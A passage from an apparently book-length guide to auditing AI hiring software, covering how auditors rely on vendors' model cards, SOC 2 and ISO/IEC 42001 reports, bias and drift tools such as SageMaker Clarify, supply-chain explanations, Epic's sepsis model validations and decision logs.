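The written agreement is simple when the application vendor deals directly with the model's developer. Often, though, the vendor rents the model through a cloud company and has no contract with the developer. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) compares two ways to share information in such cases. Each supplier could send it directly to the provider of the high-risk system, or each company could ask its own supplier and pass the answer down the chain.

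The wording of the Act seems to favour direct agreements between the provider and each supplier, but Schnurr prefers passing information along the chain of existing contracts. A provider cannot sign an agreement with a company it cannot identify, and a distant supplier may not know that its component is used for hiring. An AI agent might also call an outside search service for the first time while it is working. Using the chain avoids dozens of new agreements and draws on what each company knows about its own suppliers.

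Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. A supplier that had advertised its model for recruitment, or knew of that use and accepted it, could not use such terms to avoid the duty. Each request would have to relate to a specific requirement of the Act, and the provider could ask for more information about components that strongly affect the system's risks. The hosted model produces the applicants' scores, so the application vendor would have a strong case for asking about it.

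The chain is more practical, but information can get lost. Hopkins and colleagues found that even explanations of a model's decisions become less accurate as companies pass them on. The cloud company also has little reason to press the developer for a better answer on behalf of one small customer. As Schnurr acknowledges, the Act barely addresses what companies further upstream owe each other, so official guidance would have to cover this. The think tank that published the paper had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Microsoft hosts other companies' models, so it would benefit from a narrow reading of the duty.

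### Keeping secrets from everyone but the auditor

Vendors have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information private. A competitor could copy a published system prompt, and applicants could write their résumés to suit it. Details of a security weakness would help attackers. Schnurr adds that performance figures can be commercially sensitive, and that a supplier with thousands of customers could receive so many vague requests that it takes longer to answer the important ones. If the duties look too heavy or uncertain, suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk uses.

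None of this justifies withholding everything. Schnurr proposes matching the method of disclosure to how sensitive the information is. A supplier can publish a component's purpose and main functions, as long as it states which version of the component it is describing. It can give test results to a customer under a non-disclosure agreement. It can give the most sensitive material, such as internal procedures or the sources of training data, to a regulator or a trusted third party that checks it and keeps it confidential.

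An independent auditor could be that third party. For the hiring software, the auditor might read the system prompt at the application vendor's office, check whether it mentions age, sex or career breaks, and run the résumé tests with suspicious lines removed. The employer would receive the findings but not the prompt. The auditor could review the platform vendor's instructions in the same way, although a large platform has less reason to agree to this for one customer.

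Schnurr notes that Article 25 of the AI Act provides no separate legal basis for this arrangement, because the supplier owes its duty to the provider. The companies can set it up by contract, and the Commission's AI Office could include it in the voluntary model terms that the Act allows it to publish. Sending the information to a regulator instead of the provider would be a bigger change, because the supplier would then owe its duty to the regulator.

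If the vendor shows a text only to the auditor, the employer must also trust the auditor's reading of it. The agreement should therefore let the auditor report which documents they read, the documents' dates and versions, and anything the vendor withheld. It should not let the vendor remove unfavourable findings by calling them confidential. The auditor can keep the wording of a prompt confidential and still report that the prompt lowers the scores of people who have taken parental leave.

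## Relying on the vendor's documents and assurance reports

Most auditors have to rely on what a platform vendor publishes about its model and on other auditors' reports on the vendor, because few will get to read the vendor's confidential instructions at its office. These documents can save a lot of work, but the auditor needs to know who wrote them, what they cover and whether anyone has checked them.

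### What model cards and system cards contain

A system card is usually longer than a model card and also covers the safeguards around the model and the tests the developer ran before release. Technical documentation is more detailed and is meant for customers or regulators, and European law requires some of it. The developer normally writes all three, so they are disclosed evidence.

A system card may also describe tests by outside experts. But Brundage and colleagues point out that developers heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Readers rarely learn whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result.

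An auditor can check many statements in these documents, though some are much easier to check than others.

| The vendor's statement | How an auditor could check it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model can read very long documents | Submit long texts with a qualification on the last page | Whether the hiring software sends the whole résumé |
| The model scored 92% on a public test | Rerun a sample of the questions | Whether the model saw the questions in training |
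| Outside experts tested the model for bias | Ask the experts what they tested and who chose the tests | What their contract stops them from disclosing |
| The developer removed personal data from the training data | Ask for the procedure and any independent review of it | How much personal data is left |

Suppose the 92% comes from a test of 10,000 questions about work histories. The auditor picks 500 of them at random, and the model answers 440 correctly, or 88%. The standard error is

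√(0.88 × 0.12 / 500) ≈ 0.0145,

which gives a 95% interval of about 85.2% to 90.8%. The developer's figure lies outside this interval, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. But the auditor may have worded the prompt differently or allowed the model less time to reason. Unless the developer published its settings, the auditor can't tell whether the claim is false or the two tests were simply different.

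### How complete the documents are

Developers rarely publish those settings in full. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, assembled about 102,000 test results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing. Where both developers and outsiders had reported results, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details and developers supplied none. Some of the missing details may be in documents that the researchers' database did not capture.

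An auditor can seldom compare a developer's result with anyone else's, because 98.2% of model-test pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as whether they publish a log of changes to the model. Scores averaged 40.69 and ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. The average was 58 in 2024, but 55 of the indicators were new in 2025 and some of the others were stricter, so the harder criteria may explain much of the fall.

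A developer could also earn a point by admitting that it lacked some information and naming the company that had it. An auditor of a system built on a third-party platform then knows whom to ask.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, rated some of the same companies much more favorably. They used language models to score the public documentation of 50 models, and xAI received about 80%. Their scheme gave 45% of the marks to safety tests and severe risks, while the Transparency Index also covered training data, computing power and how people use the model. A developer can write at length about cyberattacks and disclose almost nothing about its data, so readers need the list of questions to interpret a completeness score. Neither study tested whether the developers' statements were true.

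Documentation is often thinner for the open models used by smaller suppliers, such as the company that makes the résumé reader. Mamirov and colleagues also read 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% described the model's architecture and test metrics, but only about 60% mentioned bias or fairness, often superficially. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used software to generate an inventory for each of many Hugging Face models. Only 16.74% of the inventories included the model's technical limitations, and only 9.76% included a safety-risk assessment.

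*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that a model's popularity, measured by downloads, did not predict how complete its governance information was. Many safety sections contained only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no description of how the developer had tested it.

Even a thorough system card may omit much of the system. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), most system cards concentrate on the model and leave out the controls around it, such as who can log in, what the vendor records and how long it keeps those records. Assurance reports are a better source of information about these controls.

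### How auditors rely on reports about outsourced services

Financial auditors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a company pays another firm to run its payroll, the company's auditor still needs evidence that the payroll figures are right. The payroll firm therefore hires its own auditor, called a service auditor, to examine its controls and write a report for its customers and their auditors. A control is a procedure that prevents or catches errors, such as a rule that two people must approve every change to the software.

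In the United States, these are called System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports and follow standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes the two most common kinds. A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect customers' financial accounts. A SOC 2 report can cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity, which means the system processes data completely and accurately.

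A vendor's SOC 2 report may cover only some of these subjects. If the application vendor's report includes processing integrity, the service auditor may have checked that whole résumés reach the model. If it covers only security, the software could drop half the text of every résumé without affecting the auditor's opinion. Neither report would cover whether the scores are fair.

The best-known international equivalent, ISAE 3402, corresponds to SOC 1. HKICPA's *HKSAE 3402* (2020), the Hong Kong version, covers only controls likely to be relevant to customers' financial reporting. For security and privacy, auditors outside the United States often use the more general ISAE 3000.

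The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 402* (2018), the British version of the international standard for auditing companies that outsource work, distinguishes between type 1 and type 2 reports. In a type 1 report, the service auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked throughout a period, and describes the tests and their results.

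Suppose the platform vendor requires two engineers to approve any change to the model that customers use. A type 1 report dated 1 March would show that the rule existed on that day, but not that anyone followed it. For a type 2 report, the service auditor might check 40 changes from the previous six months for both approvals. If three changes lacked an approval, the report would list them as exceptions. It would still be useful, but the customer's auditor would want to know what those three changes did. Even if all 40 changes had both approvals, the 95% upper bound on the share of all changes missing an approval would be about 7%, by the same calculation as for the 3,000 test résumés.

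### What a report leaves out

The application vendor's report can treat the platform vendor, its subcontractor, in two ways. The inclusive method covers the subcontractor's relevant controls, and the carve-out method excludes them. In a SOC 2 examination, the application vendor's management chooses the method, according to a comparison published by the US Department of Labor (2022). If it carves out the platform vendor, the report could identify no problems and still contain no evidence about the company that runs the model. The auditor then has to seek that evidence separately, often from a report on the platform vendor. That report may in turn carve out the cloud company whose computers the platform vendor rents.

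Vendors leave some controls to the customer. The application vendor might assume, for example, that the employer deletes the accounts of recruiters who leave. Its report should list these controls, which accountants call complementary user entity controls, and the auditor has to check whether the employer has put them in place. This check matters because poor control of staff access was common in the Dutch audit.

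The report may also cover the wrong months. If the audit covers January to December 2026 and the platform vendor's type 2 report covers October 2025 to September 2026, the report omits the last three months of the audit period. The Financial Reporting Council suggests that the auditor find out what has changed since, extend the tests or examine how the customer monitors the service. Vendors often provide a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but this is only the vendor's own statement. If the report covered only 2025, the auditor could not rely on its tests alone for any of 2026. A three-month gap matters more for a language model than for a payroll system, because the vendor might replace the model in any week.

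The service auditor's tests may also have little to do with the customer's question, because one report has to serve many customers. The auditor can ask, through the employer and with the vendor's agreement, to discuss the work with the service auditor or have extra tests done. If important evidence is still missing, the British standard treats this as a scope limitation, and the auditor has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. An auditor normally can't mention the service auditor's report in a clean opinion, because the auditor who signs the opinion remains responsible for it. These rules were written for financial audits and don't bind someone auditing hiring software, but they would work well there.

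### The case for relying on them

A platform with 10,000 business customers cannot let 10,000 auditors inspect its data centres, and most of them would repeat the same tests. If one thorough examination takes 300 working days, that amounts to about 15 minutes per customer. A shared examination can also go deeper than any small customer could demand, and it is safer because fewer outsiders need access to the vendor's systems. In the US, *AS 2601* makes this sharing practical. Under this standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of listed companies, the service auditor (who examines the vendor) should be independent of the vendor but need not be independent of every customer.

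Outsourcing can reduce risk. The Financial Reporting Council notes that a specialist may have expertise and resources that its customer lacks. For example, a large cloud company would probably protect a server full of résumés better than a small application vendor would.

This argument is persuasive for controls that are the same for every customer, such as limits on who can change the model or enter the building. It is much weaker for the behaviour of the hiring software, which also depends on the application vendor's system prompt. An error in a shared report can mislead every customer that relies on it, so customers should keep some checks of their own. The PCAOB gives the example of a company recalculating part of its outsourced payroll. The employer has no formula for recalculating a résumé score, but its monthly résumé tests would serve a similar purpose.

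### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A platform vendor may also hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certified organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, carry out internal audits and correct the problems it finds. The certificate means that a certification body examined these arrangements and found that they met the standard.

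Certification does not show that a particular model is accurate or fair. The standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio, and the organisation decides how much risk to accept and justifies its choice of the listed controls. A certified vendor could have an excellent procedure for recording bias and still supply a model that lowers the scores of people with foreign names.

The certificate is still useful to an auditor. If a certified vendor cannot produce a risk assessment for the model behind the hiring software, either the certificate doesn't cover that service or the management system isn't working. The auditor should therefore check the certificate's scope, which might include the vendor's chatbot but not the programming interface that the application vendor uses.

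ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, including what their auditors must know about AI. It adds to the general rules for certifiers of management systems, which require impartiality and regular surveillance audits between full assessments. A national accreditation body can check whether a certifier meets these requirements. Some countries may not offer this accreditation yet, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses its availability as one criterion for judging a country's capacity for independent verification. An auditor should check that the certifier's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42006, since it may cover only information security.

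Newer schemes may eventually provide evidence about AI products themselves. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites legislation that Connecticut passed in 2026 to establish independent verification for AI governance. An employer could use such a scheme only after the scheme had produced findings on the hiring software or its underlying model.

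### One AI vendor's public assurance claims

LiteLLM sells an AI gateway, software that passes an application's requests to models from different companies. The application vendor might use one to switch models easily. TechInformed reported that in March 2026 LiteLLM's website described the company as certified under SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. LiteLLM offered the reports on request to customers on its enterprise plan. The word "certified" is imprecise for SOC 2, which results in an auditor's opinion rather than a certificate.

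An auditor of the hiring software could sort the main questions about the gateway like this.

| Audit question | Does the public claim answer it? |
|---|---|
| Has an outside auditor tested the gateway's controls over a period? | Yes, if the claim is true |
| Which months and services did the tests cover, and what failed? | No, the customer must request the report |
| Are the companies that host the models included? | No, the customer must check the report and perhaps get theirs too |
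| Who at the application vendor can switch the model? | Passed to the customer, which manages its own staff and settings |
| Did the model that the application requested produce the score? | Left open |
| Does an applicant's name affect the score? | Left open, and outside the subject of both standards |

The public claim answers one of the six questions, and that answer depends on the report being genuine.

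### When the reports themselves are in doubt

Also in March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve, a compliance software company, of helping hundreds of customers obtain worthless reports. DeepDelver wrote in *Delve* that the product consisted largely of pre-filled forms that customers only had to save, and that the company drafted the auditors' conclusions. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises further allegations, including that some conclusions were written before the period under examination had ended and that some controls passed despite missing evidence of access reviews or logging.

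Delve denied this, saying that independent, licensed auditors issue the reports and that the supposedly invented evidence was standard templates. It later offered customers free re-audits.

The allegations rest partly on leaked drafts. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by another compliance company, reports that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports used the same template. Auditors often reuse standard wording, so the shared template alone proves little. It would be far more serious if conclusions were written before the evidence arrived, because a type 2 report is supposed to describe what the auditor found during the period it covers. Corporate Compliance Insights supports the advice that companies holding the disputed reports should seek independent verification before relying on them.

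LiteLLM was among the vendors affected. According to TechInformed, TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. At the end of March, chief executive Krrish Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would redo both assessments with Vanta, another compliance software company, and was looking for independent auditors. LiteLLM has since published *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. A customer would have to check when the new report's period begins, because even a sound report would not cover earlier months.

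Accountants were worried about such reports before the Delve allegations. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy reported that some software vendors promised SOC 2 reports within weeks or even hours and referred customers to small accounting firms that signed large numbers of them. An auditor at a competing firm said that any five reports from some firms would be identical apart from the client's logo. Most of the critics in the article work for firms that lose business to cheaper rivals, but their complaint is easy to test by comparing reports.

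The AICPA has since told its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work, to do much the same. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says that reading one report is often not enough. Where the risk looks high, reviewers may select about five reports from different partners and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Firms that fail may have to change their quality procedures or let outsiders review their finished work. From June 2026, AICPA staff also planned to contact review teams early when a firm does SOC 2 work.

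These checks should catch careless copying, but they are less likely to catch a report tailored to the client but based on invented evidence. They may also come long after customers have relied on the report. Before accepting a report, an auditor of the hiring software can make similar, smaller checks: that the service auditor signed it after the end of the period it covers, that the tests refer to systems the vendor actually runs, and that the accounting firm will confirm it did the work.

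## Relying on the vendor's measuring tools

Vendors' documents contain few figures about a customer's own use of a model, so an auditor often has to calculate them. The large cloud platforms supply tools for this. Some measure bias or explain individual predictions. Others score text generated by a language model or detect drift, a gradual change in a system's inputs or behaviour.

These tools save work, but somebody has to choose their settings, and the code often comes from the company that runs the model. If the application vendor runs a tool and reports the results, that report is disclosed evidence, however technical it looks. An auditor who runs the tool gets examined evidence but still has to trust the code.

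### One tool, setting by setting

SageMaker Clarify, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, measures bias and explains predictions. AWS announced in *Clarify availability change* that the tool would close to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, so auditors will probably see its reports for some time.

Suppose the application vendor has a table with one row per applicant and columns for years of experience, nursing licence, sex and score. To measure bias, the vendor writes a configuration file that identifies the sensitive column (sex) and the outcome that counts as favourable. According to AWS's *Analysis Configuration Files*, Clarify can either request new predictions from the model or read existing ones from a file. An auditor needs to know which option the vendor chose, because a bias report calculated from a file doesn't show that the current model produced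 the scores.

Clarify then counts the favourable outcomes in each group and calculates a set of metrics. One of them, disparate impact, is a ratio of selection rates like the one in New York's hiring law. The tool uses its defaults for any optional settings the vendor doesn't specify.

| Setting | Default | Consequence for an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A score above 0.5 counts as a favourable outcome | The employer's real cut-off may be much higher |
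| Baseline for explanations | The tool sorts the data into 1 to 12 clusters and calculates one baseline row from each | A different baseline gives different explanations |
| Random seed | None | Running the same job twice can give slightly different explanations |
| Summary of explanations | The average size of each feature's effect, ignoring its direction | A feature that helps half the applicants can look the same as one that hurts them all |
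| Explanations for each applicant | Not included in the results | The auditor can't look up a disputed score |

The threshold alone can reverse a finding. In the earlier example, men's and women's scores had the same average but men's were more spread out, so women passed the employer's cut-off of 75 at less than half the men's rate. If the vendor converts the same scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and keeps the default threshold of 0.5, about 84% of men and 89% of women count as selected. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.06, and the software appears to favour women slightly.

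The baseline matters just as much for explanations. Clarify uses a method called SHAP, which takes the difference between an applicant's score and a baseline score and divides it among the applicant's features. Suppose a simple model adds 3 points for each year of experience, and an applicant has four years. Experience contributed +6 points against a baseline of two years, but −12 against a baseline of eight. Both figures are correct, but an applicant who saw only the second would think their experience had counted against them.

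Clarify can also explain predictions about text by replacing words, sentences or paragraphs with a placeholder and measuring how the prediction changes. This could show which lines of a résumé raised or lowered its score.

An auditor who runs Clarify can change all the defaults in the table, but not the code. The jobs run in a ready-made AWS software package, according to AWS's *Fairness, model explainability and bias detection with SageMaker Clarify*, and the only SHAP method available estimates the contributions from samples. An auditor who receives a finished report can't change anything, and should also ask for the configuration file and the data. AWS's *Model Explainability* presents the explanation tools as an aid for modellers, developers and other internal stakeholders, who would normally know how their colleagues prepared the data.

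AWS now advises customers to calculate the bias metrics with their own code, since the formulas are published and need only simple counts. This makes the calculation easier to inspect, but the auditor then has to check each customer's code for mistakes.

### Drift monitors and output scorers

AWS has also closed its drift monitor to new customers. The tool compared live data with the training data and raised an alert when they differed too much. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends several open-source replacements with very different default alert thresholds. One raises an alert when more than 30% of the input features have drifted, and another when more than 5% have. If 4 of 20 features drifted, only the second would raise an alert, but a vendor using either could truthfully tell an auditor that it monitors drift.

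Monitoring the inputs also wouldn't reveal that the platform vendor had switched to a different language model, because the résumés would look the same. Some of the replacement monitoring tools therefore measure the quality of predictions too, and one of them sends an alert by default if accuracy falls below 80%. The useless hiring tool from earlier, which rejects everyone and is 98% accurate, would pass this test. It would fail the same monitor's test of F1, a measure that is zero when a tool finds no suitable applicants. Both tests require data on which applicants were really suitable, and employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have performed.

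For language models, Microsoft offers evaluators that use language models to judge a system's responses. The auditor supplies each request and response. The evaluator for hateful and unfair content returns a severity score from 0 to 7 and a reason, and by default a score of 3 or less passes. The auditor can change this threshold, but the judging models are Microsoft's own and run on its servers. If Microsoft updated them between two audits, the pass rate could change even if the hiring software stayed the same.

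This evaluator would be of little use for checking the criterion that a name must not change the score. Suppose the software gives a man 80 points and a woman with an identical résumé 60, and writes "solid ward experience, no management background" about both. Both responses would pass, because the evaluator judges each one separately and the comment is inoffensive. The auditor has to compare the two scores to find the bias.

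### How explanations lose accuracy along a supply chain

Explanations are even less reliable when several companies' models contribute to a score. Hopkins and colleagues, whose graph of suppliers appeared earlier, studied this with a hiring tool as their example. The tool's prediction for an applicant with data *x* is

*f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*, *f*₁(*x*), …, *f*ₙ(*x*)),

where *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the suppliers' models and *h* is the part that the tool's developer built. The developer must explain each decision but has only limited access to the suppliers' models. It therefore asks each supplier for an explanation and combines these with an explanation of its own part.

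An explanation here lists how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose one more year of nursing raises a supplier's experience rating by 2, and each point of that rating raises the final score by 3. One more year then raises the final score by 2 × 3 = 6 points. But companies estimate these figures from a limited number of queries. If both estimates are 10% too high, the combined figure is 2.2 × 3.3 = 7.26, which is 21% too high.

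Hopkins and colleagues proved a general version of this for a single line of *d* models, each feeding the next. They measured error as the squared distance between the explanation that reaches the end of the chain and the one that somebody with access to the whole system would calculate. On average,

final error ≤ C₃^(*d*−1) × (error in the first supplier's explanation) + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(*d*−2)).

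Each company that passes the explanation on can multiply the existing error by C₃ and add new error, C₄. Both constants depend on how noisy the companies' estimates are, and C₃ is also larger when the models respond strongly to their inputs. If C₃ were 2, and C₄ and the first error were both 1, the limit on the error would be 1, 3, 7 and 15 for chains of one, two, three and four models.

The researchers describe this growth as exponential and give an example in which the error reaches the limit exactly. But if C₃ is below 1, the limit levels off as the chain gets longer. The proof assumes that the errors are random and average out to zero, so it doesn't cover a supplier that slants its explanations to make its model look better.

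The theorem concerns only the length of a chain. To study width too, Hopkins and colleagues simulated trees of small neural networks in which each model could have several suppliers, which had their own suppliers. They ran 50 trials with artificial data containing 12 features, explained 100 cases in each trial, and used 50 or 100 queries to estimate each explanation. As the trees grew longer or wider, the supply-chain explanations differed increasingly in direction from those calculated with full access. The median squared error also rose, although the error fell very slightly for the most accurate tenth of explanations.

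The researchers also measured how much a person would have to change their data, following the explanation, to reverse the decision. The supply-chain explanations consistently required larger changes. In the hiring example, a rejected nurse might spend three years gaining experience when a short course would have been enough.

The simulation used small networks and invented data, so it doesn't show how large the errors would be in a real hiring product. It does suggest a remedy, which is for an auditor with a test account to ignore the suppliers' explanations and query the finished product directly. Hopkins and colleagues point out that this typically takes hundreds or thousands of queries per explanation, and they assume companies avoid it for that reason. At 1,000 queries each, explaining 200 applicants' scores would take 200,000 queries, so an auditor might do it only for disputed scores.

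### A hospital checks its vendor's figures

Many American hospitals use electronic records software sold by Epic Systems, which also supplies prediction models that run inside the software. One model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for this version. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About one alert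 in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

Epic's accuracy claim depended on how it defined and timed sepsis, not on an arithmetical mistake. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that government agencies use, and left out scores from after clinicians had acted, which can raise a model's AUROC even though the warnings come too late to help anyone.

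*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies of Epic's models. Three of the models performed worse than Epic had reported.

| Model | Epic's AUROC | Outside studies' pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
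| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The gap for readmission is small. The gap for end-of-life care may partly reflect which patients were studied, because two of the three studies covered only people with cancer. The third, which covered older adults generally, found 0.82. The sepsis result is harder to dismiss, although it varied greatly between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions.

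Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The new version beat the old one at every site, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

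The hospitals still had practical problems despite a good AUROC. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or raise too many alerts. Even at the settings that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The test also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using those scores. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

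The results still depend on how sepsis is defined. They also depend on which scores are counted, so a vendor could truthfully advertise several different figures for the same model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. On the same 198,494 visits, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions they used. Under the definition used to train the model, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a common sign that the doctor already suspects sepsis.

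Epic has also made it easier for hospitals to do their own checks. In May 2024 it released free, open-source software, now called seismometer, for testing and monitoring AI models. According to Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024), Epic says the software automates the slowest part of the work, collecting the data and mapping it into a standard form. Epic's *User Guide* explains that a hospital has to combine its patients' details and outcomes with the model's inputs and outputs.

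Because the code is public, a hospital can check how the software calculates its results. But the hospital still has to decide what counts as sepsis, and if it uses billing codes, as Epic did for the first version, it might get a similarly flattering figure.

### When a platform's data is incomplete

Recalculating a figure won't reveal that some of the data is missing. Facebook gave academics data on how users interacted with links and posts, through a research partnership called Social Science One. In September 2021 The New York Times reported that the data left out about half of Facebook's American users, because they had not engaged with political pages enough for Facebook to estimate their political leanings. Facebook had told the researchers that everyone was included.

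Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the problem when he found that the data did not match a report on widely viewed posts that Facebook had published the month before. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. Researchers who had only the original dataset could have repeated every calculation correctly without noticing the error.

The hiring software's records could have a similar gap. If the résumé reader can't open some files, the application vendor's bias tool might never receive those applications, and every metric would leave out the people who sent them. Those people might mostly be applicants who used an unusual layout or applied from abroad. Comparing the vendor's export with the employer's count of applications, as before, would reveal the gap.

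### What auditors find missing from their tools

Auditors can choose from plenty of other software. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2025) examined 435 audit tools and interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems. Many of the tools helped set standards or evaluate a system, but far fewer helped with the work before and after an evaluation, such as discovering what harm a system does to people or getting someone to act on the findings. In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee and Singh (2021) compared six toolkits and also found gaps between what the software did and what practitioners needed.

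A vendor's measuring tool can calculate a ratio of selection rates, but it probably won't detect that applicants with disabilities are giving up halfway through the form.

### Checking the tool itself

The simplest check is to recalculate a metric from the raw scores, which can be done in a spreadsheet. In the example with the misleading threshold, Clarify's ratio was 1.06. An auditor who used the same rows and the employer's cut-off of 75 would get about 0.45, and could then trace the difference to the setting that caused it.

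Explanations and text scores are harder to recalculate, so the auditor can test the vendor's tool on cases with known answers. To test an explanation tool, for example, the auditor can build a tiny model that awards points only for a nursing licence. If the tool attributes part of the score to the applicant's postcode, the tool is faulty or misconfigured.

For an output scorer, the auditor could write 50 hiring comments that contain a discriminatory remark and 500 that don't. Suppose the tool flags 41 of the 50 (82%) and 10 of the 500 (2%). It then flags 3% of the comments that the hiring software wrote about real applicants. If *p* is the true share of discriminatory comments, then

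0.82*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*) = 0.03,

which gives *p* = 0.0125. Only about 1.25% of the real comments are discriminatory, and more than half of the flags are false alarms. This is a rough estimate. With only 50 planted remarks, the tool's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%, and real remarks may be subtler than the auditor's.

Comparing two tools also helps, as long as they work differently. AWS says that Clarify uses the public SHAP library, so an auditor who gets the same answer from both has checked only the settings, not the method. A more informative test is to delete the line about the nursing licence from a résumé, resubmit it and see whether the score falls by roughly the amount the explanation attributes to that line. The amounts may not match exactly, because SHAP divides credit among lines that contain similar information, but if the licence is credited with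 15 points, removing it should lower the score.

The auditor should compare the results from the programming interface with what recruiters see. The interface might return a score of 74.6 that the recruiter's screen rounds to 75. If the cut-off is 75, the software could reject an applicant who appears to have passed. The screen might also show an old score for someone who has since sent a corrected résumé. The auditor can sit with a recruiter and look up 50 applicants in both places, including several close to the cut-off.

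## Relying on the vendor's logs

An auditor sitting with a recruiter can check the scores that hiring software produces today. To find out why the software rejected a particular nurse in March, the auditor needs logs, the records that a system writes automatically as it runs. Although the system writes them, a vendor's logs are disclosed evidence, because the vendor decided what to record, how long to keep it and which parts to hand over.

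### What it takes to reconstruct one decision

Suppose the nurse scored 58 and the cut-off was 75. The auditor would need nine things to reconstruct what happened.

| Item | In the nurse's case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The résumé text that reached the model | A résumé cut short looks like a weak one |
| Output | The score of 58 and the written reasons | Nobody can confirm what the model returned |
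| Time | 3 March, 14:07:22 | The auditor can't tell whether an update came before or after |
| Model version | The exact dated version, not just the product name | The auditor may test the wrong model |
| Settings | The temperature, which controls how random the answers are | The auditor can't tell how much a repeated score should vary |
| System prompt | The full text, or a version number that leads to it | An instruction about career breaks goes unnoticed |
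| Retrieved documents | The hospital's list of required qualifications | Nobody notices that the list was out of date |
| Tool calls | A query to the nursing register and the answer | A mistake in the register looks like the model's mistake |
| Human action | The recruiter who opened the résumé and rejected it | The auditor can't tell whether a person reviewed the case |

These records also need a shared identifier, because three companies may each hold some of them. Since scores vary from run to run, the auditor should repeat the request, perhaps 20 times, to see whether a score of 58 is typical. This is possible only while the platform still offers that version of the model.

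### What developers log

Developers seem to log little that would help an auditor. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examines the code of 85 open-source projects. Each project used at least one of 20 software libraries for responsible machine learning, such as tools that measure bias or explain predictions, so its developers had shown some interest in the subject.

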